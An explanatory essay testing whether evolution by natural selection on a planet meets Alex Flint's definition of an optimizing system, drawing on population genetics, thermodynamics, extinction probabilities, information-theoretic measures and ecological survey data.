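# Can evolution by natural selection be modelled as an optimizing system that starts from any living arrangement of matter?

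## The proposal, and what a system must do to count as optimizing

Evolution by natural selection is the change in a population's inherited traits that occurs when organisms with some traits leave more descendants than organisms with others. Some biologists describe it as a kind of optimization, and others object that nothing in nature is looking for a best solution. In mathematics, optimizing means finding the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value. In a looser sense, which requires neither a function nor a best value, a system optimizes if it moves from many different starting points into a small range of outcomes and returns to that range after a disturbance.

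Alex Flint developed this looser sense in *The ground of optimization*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, to clarify a word often used in debates about artificial intelligence. A commenter on the essay proposed that natural selection on a planet meets his definition, with every living arrangement of matter as a possible starting point and every roughly stable community of living things as a possible outcome. The proposal is only a few lines long, but it is an empirical claim, and population genetics, ecology and the fossil record all bear on it.

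### Flint's definition

An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends towards a target set of configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so after perturbations. A configuration is one complete state of the system, and the configuration space is the set of all its possible states. A perturbation is a change that something outside the modelled process makes to the system, such as a push.

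A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system. The basin of attraction is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target set is the bottom of the valley, or all the low points if the floor is uneven. If someone pushes the ball sideways while it is rolling, it still comes to rest at a low point. Flint notes that the ball recovers from changes to its position and speed, but stops rolling if someone swaps it for a cube. The basin also ends at the ridge, and a ball on the far side rolls somewhere else.

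A satellite in orbit does not count as an optimizing system, because a small push puts it into a slightly different orbit and nothing draws it back. Yet its path is at least as regular as the ball's, and an astronomer could predict it far ahead. So neither regular behaviour nor staying the same for a long time is enough. A species that has hardly changed in a million years might be like the ball or like the satellite, and an observer who never sees it disturbed cannot tell which.

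The satellite's failure also depends on the target. Thin air slows satellites in low orbits until they eventually come down. If the target set is "wreckage on the Earth's surface", such a satellite passes in the same way as the ball. The person who made the proposal about natural selection pointed this out in her comments on the essay. The test applies to a system paired with a target, so the same object can pass with one target and fail with another.

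Flint treats his target sets as attractors. In a dynamical system (anything whose state changes over time according to a rule), an attractor is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach and stay near. His definition does not require a designer, an intention or a mind, or a separate part of the system that optimizes the rest. His main living example is a tree, which grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or a stump, without one part optimizing the others. This makes the definition easier to apply to evolution, which has no separate chooser either.

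Flint did not apply the idea to evolution himself. When he discussed the tree, he set natural selection aside because it may explain how trees came to exist but does not drive the growth of any individual tree. He did describe life on Earth as an optimizing system with an outer rim, and an existential catastrophe as the crossing of that rim, but he did not name the target set. He also addressed the problem that a sealed system eventually runs down, whatever it was tending towards before. His remedy is to assume an outside supply of energy or to judge the system only up to a chosen time. The first assumption is natural for a planet that orbits a star.

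His definition is one of several. *Defining optimization*, an undated page by researchers seeking a formal definition, lists the difficult cases and reports that no definition is generally accepted yet.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. The most frequently cited statement of these conditions is in *The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970). Lewontin wrote that a population will change while three conditions hold: individuals differ in form, physiology or behaviour; the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. He did not specify a mechanism of inheritance or require resources to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster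 than the other.

Lewontin's wording requires fitness itself to be heritable, which is more than evolution by natural selection needs. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a simple counterexample. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, that height is heritable, and that height makes no difference to reproduction in the next generation. The population has become taller, although nobody inherited any fitness. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) compares several later statements, including one of Lewontin's own, that require the trait to be heritable instead. Mark Ridley gives the bluntest version in his textbook, where he says that natural selection does not occur if any of the conditions fails.

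Fitness is the expected rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment. Biologists also use the word for many other quantities. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into short-term rates that a modeller assigns to each type and long-term outcomes that the modeller then derives.

The word "rate" is included because counting offspring can miss selection. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell that both reproduce by splitting in two. Type A splits every day and type B every second day. Every cell has two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference between the types. But the number of A cells doubles each day, while the number of B cells grows by a daily factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.41. After ten days, one A cell has become 1,024 cells and one B cell 32.

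The words "type" and "expected" separate fitness from luck. Two genetically identical plants can leave very different numbers of seeds if a cow steps on one of them. Abrams (2012), in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, distinguishes the fitness of a type from the success of a particular individual, and argues that selection concerns differences between types. On his account, differences in fitness between types can cause evolution if "fitness" means an underlying tendency of the type, but it is reasonable to deny that they can if it means only a count of what happened.

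"Environment" is included because the same two types can multiply at the same rate in one environment and at very different rates in another. In experiments that Lewontin describes, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA in a test tube. The original strand and a mutant both doubled in 1.0 minute. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0.

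Much of population genetics works with relative fitness, which is a type's fitness compared with that of other types in the population. A type's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness. This rule gives only proportions. Smith and colleagues point out that the modeller sets the population's size separately, so average fitness in such a model can fall to any level without the population shrinking. This matters here because the proposed target set concerns the numbers of living things as well as their kinds.

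### The proposal

A reader of Flint's essay who worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory showed it to a colleague there and posted her comments. The proposal came out of a conversation between the two of them about whether evolution is an optimization process. It defines the system as follows:

- All configurations: every arrangement of matter on a planet, living or non-living.
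- Basin of attraction: every arrangement of matter on a planet that meets the definition of a living thing. (The comment has "basis of attraction", which means the same.)
- Target set: every arrangement of living things in which "the type and number of living things remains approximately stable".

Her first example was predators and prey, which she argued evolve together until they are about equal in their ability to survive. If a predator becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey, it dies out too, and the remaining animals are in balance. Coexistence and collapse therefore both count as reaching the target, which makes it easier to reach than the word "balance" suggests. Her second example was a change of climate, which she thought life would absorb in much the same way, though she gave no separate argument for this.

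She also limited the claim. Living things can be in balance in many ways, so the system is like a ball on a bumpy surface with many valleys. She therefore thought it wrong to say that natural selection optimized for intelligence. The system fell into a valley where intelligence happened to arise, and it may not have reached the bottom, since humans could turn out to be the predator that destroys itself by its own success. Flint's definition also doesn't require the target set to be "best", or even better than what came before. She called "optimize" a loaded word, and blamed its use in connection with natural selection for much trouble over human races and the treatment of animals.

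With these limits, the proposal is that life on a planet settles down, which is more modest than most claims that evolution optimizes. It does not include the claims that organisms become better designed or more complex, or that average fitness rises. The proposal could be true without any claim about good design being true, and many of those claims could hold even if life did not settle down.

### Four tests

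To check the proposal against evidence, one can break it into four questions:

1. Is the target set smaller than the basin of attraction?
2. Does the system tend towards the target set from anywhere in the basin?
3. Does it return to the same target set after a perturbation?
4. Would the tendency vanish if there were no heritable differences for selection to act on?

The first three come from Flint's definition. The fourth is an addition, because the definition contains no condition on what causes the tendency.

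The target must be smaller than the starting set, so a system that merely stays as it is does not count as optimizing. Flint's example is water in a capped bottle. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the starting and final sets are the same. A planet on which life simply carried on would fail for the same reason. The proposal meets the requirement only if stable arrangements of living things are a small part of all living arrangements, and people can disagree about how to measure that.

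The condition about starting points is demanding, because "anywhere in the basin" covers every living planet that physics allows. A single kind of living community that went on changing forever would be a counterexample. But the system only has to tend towards the target, and the colleague stressed that it need never get there. A defender could therefore describe any planet that has not settled as still on its way. An observer can check the ball's progress independently, because friction uses up its energy as it rolls and the remaining energy can be measured. For evolution, someone has to find a comparable quantity or show in some other way that the system is getting closer to the target.

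A system recovers if it returns to the target set, even if it ends up at a different member of that set. A ball kicked from one hollow into another still passes, and so would a planet that lost its large reptiles and settled down again with large mammals in their place. Flint's billiard balls do not pass. They always come to rest, but if someone moves one while they are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement, and Flint finds no small set of arrangements to which they keep returning. If "stable" covers nearly any community that persists for a while, evolution may pass only in the way that billiard balls would pass if the target were "at rest".

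A disease that kills half the animals on a planet needs no separate treatment, because it leaves another living arrangement of matter, and if every living arrangement tends towards the target, so does this one. Disturbances that alter the background conditions, such as a lasting change in the heat the planet receives from its star, are harder to handle because the old basin and target set may no longer exist afterwards.

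The question about heritable differences matters because populations can settle down without any selection. Smith and colleagues note that all biological populations are subject to crowding, in which a high rate of reproduction makes the population denser and density lowers the rate again. A tank of genetically identical algae with a steady supply of nutrients can therefore level off at a steady number. Differences in survival can also produce stability without heredity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a case, due to Earnshaw-White, in which offspring do not inherit their parents' traits but some types survive better than others, and the population still evolves to a stable equilibrium. If the living world settles down for reasons like these, it may well be an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but not because of natural selection.

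We can apply this test by imagining the planet with the same births, deaths, feeding and crowding, but without heritable differences within each species. Wolves still give birth to wolves and hares to hares, but no wolf passes on longer legs than another. If the planet then settles as readily as before, ecology explains the result. The description must also specify the level at which selection acts, because the experiment leaves the differences between species in place, and Lewontin held that his principles apply to whole species and communities as well as to individuals.

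Selection may continue even when a population at the target shows no visible change. Lewontin observed that in a population at equilibrium under selection, the fitness of parents and offspring is no longer correlated, so his 1970 conditions no longer hold. But selection may still be keeping the population at that equilibrium. Darwin studied plant species with two or three forms of flower, which differ mainly in the length of their reproductive organs. He thought that this arrangement promotes crossing between plants and that his theory explained why the forms persist together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the adaptation in this case as a persistent lack of change. To find out whether selection is keeping a population stable, one has to ask what would happen to it without the heritable differences.

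## Choosing the configurations and the basin

The proposal's configuration space contains every arrangement of matter on a planet, which taken literally means the position and motion of every atom. Biologists rarely describe life that way, and the description they choose affects what they can prove about whether the system converges.

### Three levels of description

A physicist could describe a pond of algae, water fleas and a few fish as a collection of atoms. This description covers every possible state, including a pond whose last fish has died, a frozen pond and a pond with no life in it, and the laws of physics determine how each state leads to the next. But nobody can do the calculation, and the description has no term for "fish". It also has no resting point, because the atoms keep moving even when the number of fish is steady.

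An ecologist would instead write down three numbers, say 2 million algal cells, 5,000 water fleas and 40 fish, with a rule for how each number affects the others. This description is detailed enough to state the proposed target, which concerns the kinds and numbers of living things. For some rules, one can prove that the numbers settle at fixed values or cycle. But the description leaves out variation within each species, and therefore natural selection. Suppose two ponds have the same three numbers, but half the water fleas in one of them have inherited resistance to a parasite. When the parasite arrives, the ponds will change differently, and nobody could predict this from the three numbers. The list also has no entry for a species that does not exist yet.

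Population geneticists usually track the frequency of each gene variant, meaning its share of all copies of the gene. Many theorems about where selection leads are about these frequencies. Like relative fitness, frequencies don't show the size of the population. A variant can rise from 10% to 90% while the number of water fleas falls from 5,000 to 50. Frequencies also don't always show how the variants are combined. Water fleas carry two copies of most genes, so if variants A and B are equally common, half the fleas might carry two As and half two Bs, or every flea might carry one of each. Selection may act differently on these two populations even though their frequencies are the same.

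A result at one level may therefore not hold at another. A population can shrink while its gene frequencies stay the same, or keep its size while one type replaces another. Testing the proposal requires the number of individuals of each heritable type in every species, and the conditions they depend on, such as the nutrients in the water. For example, counts of 3,000 resistant water fleas and 2,000 non-resistant ones give both the total, 5,000, and the resistant share, 60%. The list must also include types that could arise later, so most of its counts are zero until a mutation produces the first individual of a type.

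When Flint analyses a computer that is solving an optimization problem, he starts from the physical system and takes the arrangements of the machine's atoms as the configuration space. He warns against using the numbers in the calculation, because the modeller may then study only the part that changes and leave out whatever changes it. On his approach, a list of organisms and nutrients summarizes the planet's physical state, and each list stands for an enormous number of arrangements of atoms. The target then concerns only what is on the list, such as the numbers of fish and fleas, which can settle even though the water around them never does. Flint was unsure whether dynamical systems theory covers attractors that work along only some of a system's dimensions. A review posted with *The ground of optimization* describes such attractors as completely standard.

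### The planet's boundary and the entropy objection

A commenter on Flint's essay objected that no closed physical system can fit the definition. An optimizing system goes from many possible states to few, but by the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system does not fall. Entropy roughly measures how many arrangements of particles are compatible with a system's overall condition. The commenter's example was a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores. The fungus uses up nutrients and gives off heat as it grows, and in the commenter's view the atoms can form a box with a grown mushroom in vastly more ways than a box with spores and unused food, even though a mushroom looks more orderly than dirt.

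Daniel C gives a deeper reason in a post on the thermodynamics of optimization. The laws of physics are reversible at the finest level, so two different exact starting states can never lead to the same final state. A closed system as a whole therefore cannot go from many possible states to few, but part of it can if the rest ends up with more possible states, for instance by absorbing waste heat.

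A planet is not closed in the required sense, because sunlight enters it and heat leaves it. *Is the Primordial Soup Done Yet?* quotes the definition from a standard textbook, *Thermal Physics* by Charles Kittel and Herbert Kroemer: a closed system has constant energy, volume and number of particles, and constant outside influences. Flint's first repair allows the modeller to treat the planet's star as an outside supply of power, even though he asks for systems that contain everything involved in the optimizing.

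His other repair, a time limit, accounts for the star eventually burning out. It doesn't solve the mushroom case, because entropy in the sealed box rises from the first hour.

Someone replying to the commenter pointed out that the system needs somewhere to put its entropy as well as a power supply. Earth returns to space about as much energy as it receives, so life does not run on a surplus of energy. But sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin, while Earth radiates at an average of about 255 kelvin. Earth emits around twenty infrared photons for every photon of sunlight it absorbs, so the energy leaves in a much more disordered form.

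The reply also quantified the requirement, stating that a system that narrows its possible states by X bits must pass at least X bits of entropy to its surroundings. For example, going from 1,024 equally likely states to one is a reduction of 10 bits. A rough calculation from Earth's heat output suggests that Earth exports more than 10<sup>37</sup> bits of entropy every second. Entropy therefore does not stop life from settling into a smaller set of states, though this is no reason to expect that life will do so.

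The boundary also determines what counts as a perturbation. An asteroid impact is one, because the asteroid comes from outside the planet. A volcanic eruption is part of the planet's own behaviour if the description includes every atom, but a perturbation if it includes only living things and their food. The colleague who made the proposal showed how much freedom this gives with the example of a billiard table. She argued that without friction, every ball would eventually fall into a pocket. If friction counts as an outside perturbation, an ordinary billiard table is also an optimizing system with "all balls in pockets" as its target, and friction keeps it from reaching that target. A defender of the proposal could likewise dismiss anything that keeps life from settling as an outside perturbation, so the modeller has to say in advance which influences are outside the system.

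### Which living arrangements belong in the basin

The proposed basin is every arrangement of matter that meets the definition of a living thing. Definitions of life usually apply to organisms, but the basin has to consist of states of a whole planet. The natural reading is that it includes every state in which the planet has at least one living thing on it, so the result depends on what counts as alive.

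Biologists have not agreed on a definition. One common approach looks at metabolism: a living thing takes in matter and energy and uses them to maintain itself. The biologist John Maynard Smith counted as alive any population of things that multiply, vary and pass on their differences. NASA's working definition is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". They give different answers in borderline cases:

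| Definition | Virus | Dormant bacterial spore | Mule with no other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | No, it has none of its own | Doubtful, since almost nothing happens inside it | Yes |
| Multiplication, variation and heredity (Maynard Smith) | Yes, when it has host cells | Yes, if it can wake and divide | No, it is sterile |
| Self-sustaining and able to evolve (NASA) | Usually no, because it depends on its host | Yes, if it can wake and divide | No |

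The most important counterexample is a mule alone on an otherwise barren planet with breathable air. The mule has to be free of microbes, because a real mule's gut bacteria might outlive it. The microbe-free mule is alive by the test of metabolism, but it starves within weeks, leaving the planet lifeless. The planet was in the proposed basin but never tended towards a stable set of living things, so on this definition of life the proposal is false as it stands.

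A dead planet is not in the target, even though its number of living things stays stable at zero. The target is a set of arrangements of living things, and a dead planet has none. If a dead planet counted, life could not fail to reach the target, and even an event that killed everything would be a success.

A definition based on evolution excludes the mule but still admits a fertile pair of sheep, which would starve on the same planet. With a large pile of hay, they would multiply for a while and starve later. Whether a living arrangement lasts depends on its surroundings as well as on the organisms. Flint's own example allows for this by starting the tree from any configuration that contains a *viable* tree, which excludes a dead stump or a seed on concrete.

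For a planet, "viable" could mean that at least one kind of organism can increase from low numbers, using supplies that the planet and its star keep renewing. Algae in a sunlit sea meet this condition, but the sheep with their hay do not. If the basin were instead defined as whichever planets end up stable, the claim that everything in the basin tends towards stability would be true by definition. The viability condition avoids this problem because a biologist can measure whether algae grow and whether their nutrients return to the water without knowing whether the community will ever become stable.

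Even then the edge of the basin is blurred, because small populations can die out by bad luck. Suppose that each cell of a new colony either divides, with probability 0.6, or dies, with probability 0.4. Each cell leaves 1.2 daughters on average, so the colony should grow. But a single cell's line still has some chance *q* of dying out. This happens if the cell dies at once, or if it divides and both daughters' lines die out. So *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*<sup>2</sup>, and the relevant solution is *q* = 2/3. With ten founders, the chance that all ten lines die out is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.7%. At the level of species numbers, a planet therefore belongs to the basin with some probability, which rises quickly with the number of organisms it starts with.

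In choosing the basin, the modeller decides both where the system can start and which disturbances it will survive. The review of *The ground of optimization* argues that Flint's clause about perturbations is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves a system inside its basin cannot stop it from tending to the target. If the basin included everything alive, life would recover even from a disaster that left only one mule, although mules are almost always sterile.

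The origin of life lies outside the basin, because a lifeless planet does not meet the starting condition. The proposal does not need to explain how matter first entered the basin, since a ball in a valley is an optimizing system however it got there. Selection may also begin before matter enters the basin. The RNA strands in Spiegelman's test tubes were under selection, although they could not copy themselves without an enzyme that the experimenters supplied. Under NASA's definition of life, something like selection among molecules could have come before life.

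### Extinction and the time limit

Extinction is a second state in which the numbers stop changing, because no organisms are left to reproduce. Mathematicians call such a state absorbing, because a system can enter it but never leave. Life might arise again from chemistry, but nobody knows how long that would take, and natural selection could not cause it without organisms to select. Extinction is therefore permanent in this model.

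An absorbing state is a problem even if entering it is very unlikely in any given year. Suppose an event that sterilizes the planet has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year. The probability that life survives *t* years is then (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>*t*</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−*t*/1,000,000,000</sup>.

| Time limit | Probability that life survives |
|---|---|
| 10 million years | 0.99 |
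| 693 million years | 0.50 |
| 1 billion years | 0.37 |
| 4 billion years | 0.018 |
| 10 billion years | 0.00005 |

The extinction risk is invented and is the same in every row. If "tends towards the target" requires life to survive on at least 99 planets in 100, the system meets this requirement over ten million years but not over a billion. With no time limit, extinction is certain. The claim that life on a planet is an optimizing system is therefore incomplete without a time period.

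Extinction is certain only if the yearly risk does not fall too fast. Suppose the risk stayed at one in a billion for the first billion years and then halved with each further billion. The expected number of sterilizing events over all time would be 2, and life would survive forever on about 13.5% of planets. But stars do not last forever, so this exception is only theoretical.

It is tempting to read a low risk from the fact that life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years. At a risk of one in a billion per year, about one living planet in 55 would last that long, and any biologist asking the question would be on one of those. Earth's record is therefore weak evidence about the risk. (What could actually kill everything is a separate matter.)

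*Defining optimization* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, suggesting that optimization can be a temporary property of a system's path. Physical systems are often ergodic, which means roughly that they eventually pass through all the states open to them. No such system stays near a target forever, yet people plainly see optimization in the physical world.

Another option is to consider only planets where life survives. In some population models, every population eventually dies out, but the sizes of those still surviving settle into a long-lasting pattern. This approach is reasonable because it separates whether life settles down from whether it lasts. But it leaves out every failure. If life died out on nine planets in ten under some rule, the rule would still look excellent if only the tenth were examined, so the survival rate has to be reported alongside the result.

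### Making the basin larger on paper

Flint requires the target to be smaller than the basin. One of his readers pointed out that a modeller can always meet this requirement by adding dummy variables that may start with any value and that the system's rule resets to zero at every step. The basin then contains every combination of their starting values, while the target contains only the zeros, so the modeller can make the basin as large as they like. For example, a model of a planet could include a hundred imaginary switches that all turn off after a second. These would multiply the number of starting states by 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, without affecting any organism.

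Real details can have the same effect. Fallen leaves can lie on a forest floor in countless patterns, and nearly all of these patterns end up as much the same soil. If the description records where each leaf fell, the forest seems to converge from an immense number of states to a few, but only because the leaves rot.

The reader suggested using the simplest description that fits, but admitted that people would still disagree about which one is simplest. He hoped for a guarantee like the one for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Switching between two given programming languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the output. He doubted that a similar guarantee exists for optimizing systems, and nobody seems to have found one.

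*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space*, an essay on the same idea of optimization, compares the basin and the target by probability instead of by number of states. One reason is that counting states doesn't work when both sets are infinite. A program that calculates square roots can start from any positive number and finish in a small interval around the answer, but mathematically the interval contains as many numbers as the whole range. Another reason is that a large set of states may be very improbable. If the system was already more likely to be in the target than in the basin, the essay does not treat moving to the target as optimization.

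Whether this removes the dummy switches depends on where the probabilities come from. If every setting is equally likely, "all off" has a probability of one in 2<sup>100</sup> and the trick still works. If the probabilities describe how the switches are usually found, which is nearly always off, the switches add almost nothing. The remedy needs a realistic estimate of how common different living arrangements are, but biologists have only one living planet on which to base it.

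A more practical rule is to keep a variable only if changing it would change the later kinds or numbers of living things. This rule excludes the imaginary switches and, nearly always, the exact position of a fallen leaf. It keeps the amount of nitrogen in the soil. It also keeps the resistant water fleas, because they affect what happens when the parasite comes. The rule doesn't settle every case, since a leaf can occasionally shade a seedling, but modellers can test by experiment whether a variable matters.

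The colleague found a related problem in Flint's capped bottle. He had rejected it as an optimizing system because the water starts and ends in the same set of states. She asked why the basin should not include states with water elsewhere in the room. Suppose the room is sealed and the cap lets water molecules in but never out. The molecules outside bounce around until they hit the cap and pass through, so in time all the water is inside the bottle. The bottle is an optimizing system with this larger basin but not with the old one, although the cap and the water behave the same way in both cases.

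Such a cap could not work by itself. Daniel C discusses a better-known version, Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that lets gas particles through a partition in only one direction. A particle on the far side may have started there or come through the door. Because physics is reversible, something has to preserve the difference between these two cases, so the demon's memory fills up as the gas becomes more orderly. A one-way cap would likewise need a memory or a place to dump heat. But the colleague's point does not depend on the cap, because a bottle of silica gel, the drying agent often packed with new shoes, also collects water vapour from a sealed room, warming the room slightly.

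Her remedy was to require a basin larger than the target and judge the system by its behaviour. This works well for the bottle, because with an ordinary cap, water outside stays outside, and no basin that includes it will make the system pass. The one-way cap and the ordinary cap look alike only if all the water starts inside. Similarly, we cannot tell whether life tends towards stability by looking at a planet where every community is already stable. The basin has to include viable communities that are still changing, such as a few species newly arrived on bare ground, or the species on an island that rats have just reached.

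## Saying what a stable set of living things is

The proposal's target is every arrangement of living things in which their type and number stay "approximately stable". That phrase could mean many things. In *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions* (1997), Volker Grimm and Christian Wissel found 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts in the ecological literature.

Whether a planet's state belongs to the target depends on what happens next, so a single observation is not enough to tell. A lake with 400 perch today may have 400 next year, or its population may be halfway through a crash. The modeller therefore has to choose a period and decide how much change still counts as "approximately stable". The period matters because nearly every lake would count as stable over a month but very few would over ten thousand years.

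### Four possible targets

Four definitions cover most of what a defender of the proposal might mean:

- Steady numbers: the same species remain, and each stays close to a fixed number, say within 10% of 400 perch. After a small disturbance the numbers return. Mathematicians call this a stable equilibrium.
- Permanence: there are two positive limits, *m* and *M*, such that the number of each species eventually stays between them, whatever numbers the community starts from, as long as every species is present.
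- Steady species count: the number of species stays within a range, such as four to six, but the species themselves may change.
- Uninvadability: no mutant or immigrant that could turn up is able to increase from low numbers.

Permanence allows the perch to swing between 100 and 2,000 forever, even irregularly. It excludes cycles whose low point depends on the starting numbers, because whatever lower limit the modeller chose, some starting numbers would take the perch below it. The lower limit *m* also has to be large enough to matter, because if it is half a fish, the equations may predict survival in a lake where the last perch has died.

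New species can still invade a permanent community. Suppose pike, perch and algae persist together until carp arrive and push out the perch. The new community may be just as permanent. If something similar happens every century, the lake does not meet the first two definitions over a thousand years, but it may have had four to six species throughout.

Whether a community is uninvadable depends on which species could arrive. In the 1990s, Richard Law and Daniel Morton simulated the assembly of communities from a fixed pool of species. Some pools led to a community that none of the remaining species could enter. Others led to an endless cycle in which invading species turned each community into the next. Adding species to the pool can make an uninvadable community invadable, even though the community and its habitat have not changed.

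Of the four definitions, only uninvadability takes into account heritable types that don't exist yet. A lake's populations can stay steady for a thousand years because no fitter mutant has appeared. The other definitions also leave it unclear what a "type" is. If it means a species, the lake can stay in the target while its perch evolve a new body shape. If it means a heritable variety, the same change takes the lake out of the target until one variety has replaced the other or their proportions have settled.

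### How small each target is

Flint's definition does not specify how much smaller than the basin the target has to be. Suppose ten species could live in the lake, each either present or absent. Excluding the empty lake, there are 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 possible communities. If 4 of them count as stable, reaching one of the 4 narrows the possibilities by a factor of about 256, which is 8 bits because each bit is one halving. If 900 count as stable, the narrowing is only about 0.2 bits.

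| Target | Communities in the target | Narrowing in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One particular community | 1 | 10.0 |
| Four particular communities | 4 | 8.0 |
| Any community of exactly five species | 252 | 2.0 |
| Any community of four to six species | 672 | 0.6 |
| Nearly any community | 900 | 0.2 |

A steady species count is a broad target in this lake, because showing that the lake always ends up with four to six species rules out only about a third of the possibilities.

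Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a more general version of this calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks all possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, achieving the second best of eight outcomes counts for 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

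A planet has no preferences, so the modeller has to supply the ranking. The modeller can use just two ranks, stable and unstable, which gives the numbers in the table, or order the 1,023 communities from steadiest to least steady. With the full ordering, a lake that ended up with the thirtieth steadiest community would score about 5.1 bits. As the review of *The ground of optimization* mentions, Flint's system either arrives in the target set or does not, while improbability is a matter of degree.

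The result depends heavily on what the modeller expects without optimization. Counting communities treats each one as equally likely, which becomes absurd with a larger pool of species. If 1,000 species could reach the lake, a typical random combination would contain about 500 of them. Ending up with 20 to 60 species would then score more than 670 bits, mostly because the baseline is a lake that could feed about 500 species. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem. Her example was that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure has to reflect that difference somehow.

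Yudkowsky allows for an unequal baseline and describes the measure as the surprise an observer would feel if they assumed no optimization process was present. A reader of his post objected that surprise alone isn't evidence of an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance alone would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. One has to compare how probable the outcome is with the optimizer and without it. For the lake, this is the earlier test of removing the heritable differences. If the same four communities result with or without those differences, the possible outcomes did narrow by 8 bits, but selection didn't cause the narrowing.

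### The charge that anything can be an optimizer

Several readers of Flint's essay complained that his definition is too broad. For example, the temperature of a metal bar evens out from almost any starting pattern, so the bar would count as an optimizing system. Rotting leaves are a similar case. One reader asked whether a galaxy with a black hole at its centre is optimizing for a bigger black hole. If life meets the definition only in the way the bar does, the proposal is true but not very informative.

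The first of two complaints is that an observer can wait to see what happens and then name the outcome as the target. *Defining optimization* compares this to the argument that any series of choices maximizes some utility function, since one can always write a function that gives the highest value to exactly those choices. It does not consider the complaint a serious threat to a definition, but says that a good definition has to deal with it.

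The usual reply is to specify the target before looking at the outcome. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know, after 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence, that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answers that we should assume a mind with a certain goal only if doing so shortens the total description of events, including the description of the goal. Describing an arbitrary sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits, so naming it as the goal afterwards doesn't shorten the description. If someone had announced the sequence beforehand, the probability of matching it by chance would have been about one in a billion.

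The same calculation applies to the lake. Picking out 4 communities from 1,023 takes about 35 bits, because there are roughly 45 billion ways to choose them. Each lake that ends up in one of the 4 then takes 8 fewer bits to describe. With a single lake, a list drawn up afterwards adds far more bits than it removes, and it takes five or more such lakes to make the total description shorter. For whole planets, biologists have only one case. A target defined by a short general rule, such as "no available species can invade", takes far fewer bits to state, and ecologists can check it on many lakes and islands that weren't used to choose it.

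Fixing the target beforehand does not exclude the metal bar, because a physicist can write down "the same temperature throughout" before heating it, and the bar will reach that state every time. That leaves the second complaint, that some real targets are too dull to deserve the word "optimization". *Defining optimization* accepts that simple systems with attractors are optimizers, just not very interesting ones. Yudkowsky adds a condition that would exclude many of them, that no better description avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always lands heads, for example, one can just say so. In his view, describing something as optimization is most useful when nobody can predict the intermediate steps but people can predict that the final outcome will fall in a narrow range.

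By that standard, a community would be a more interesting case than the bar if its number of species were predictable but the species themselves were not. *Experimental zoogeography of islands* (Simberloff and Wilson, 1969) reports something close to this. Daniel Simberloff and Edward O. Wilson fumigated six small mangrove islands in Florida, killing the insects, spiders and other arthropods, and counted the species that recolonized them. Within 250 days, all but the most distant island had about as many species as untreated islands, although many were not the species that had lived there before. New arrivals and local extinctions explain the recovery, which was too quick for selection to have contributed much.

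### Species turnover in present-day communities

We can compare the definitions with long-running surveys of real communities. Maria Dornelas and colleagues (2014), in *Assemblage Time Series Reveal Biodiversity Change but Not Systematic Loss*, compiled 100 series of repeated counts from the sea, fresh water and land, covering more than 35,000 species in about 6 million records. For each place, they estimated the trend in the number of species and measured how quickly the list of species diverged from the original.

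They found no general decline in the number of species, as increases in some places offset decreases in others. But the mix of species changed by around 10% a decade on average, faster than the random baseline models predicted. *The geography of biodiversity change in marine and terrestrial assemblages* (Shane Blowes and colleagues, 2019) later analysed more than 50,000 time series from 239 studies. The average trend in species number was again close to zero, while about 28% of species were replaced by others each decade.

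If each species were equally likely to disappear and none came back, a turnover of 28% a decade would leave only 19% of the original species after 50 years. The real loss is probably smaller, because rare species can disappear from a place and later return, and a surveyor who misses a species one year and finds it the next records a change that never happened. Even so, an average community in these data does not keep a fixed list of species for a human lifetime.

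The surveys give more support for steady numbers when populations are considered one at a time. *A balance of winners and losers in the Anthropocene* (Dornelas et al., 2019) examined 23,241 populations from 158 communities and detected no significant trend in 85% of them, while 8% increased and 7% decreased. However, the absence of a significant trend is weak evidence of stability, since a short and noisy series can hide a large change. The study also found that local extinctions and new arrivals were both speeding up, at roughly balanced rates.

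A flat average does not show that anything holds the species count in place. The satellite's orbit was steady too, but nothing restored it after a push. In *Community-level regulation of temporal trends in biodiversity* (2017), Nicholas Gotelli and colleagues looked for a restoring tendency in 59 plant and animal communities with at least ten years of annual counts. They compared each community with a random walk, in which every change starts from the current value and nothing pulls it back. Most communities stayed within narrower limits than a random walk would. Counting errors can produce the same pattern, because an unusually high count tends to be followed by a lower one, but the team found little sign that such errors explained the result.

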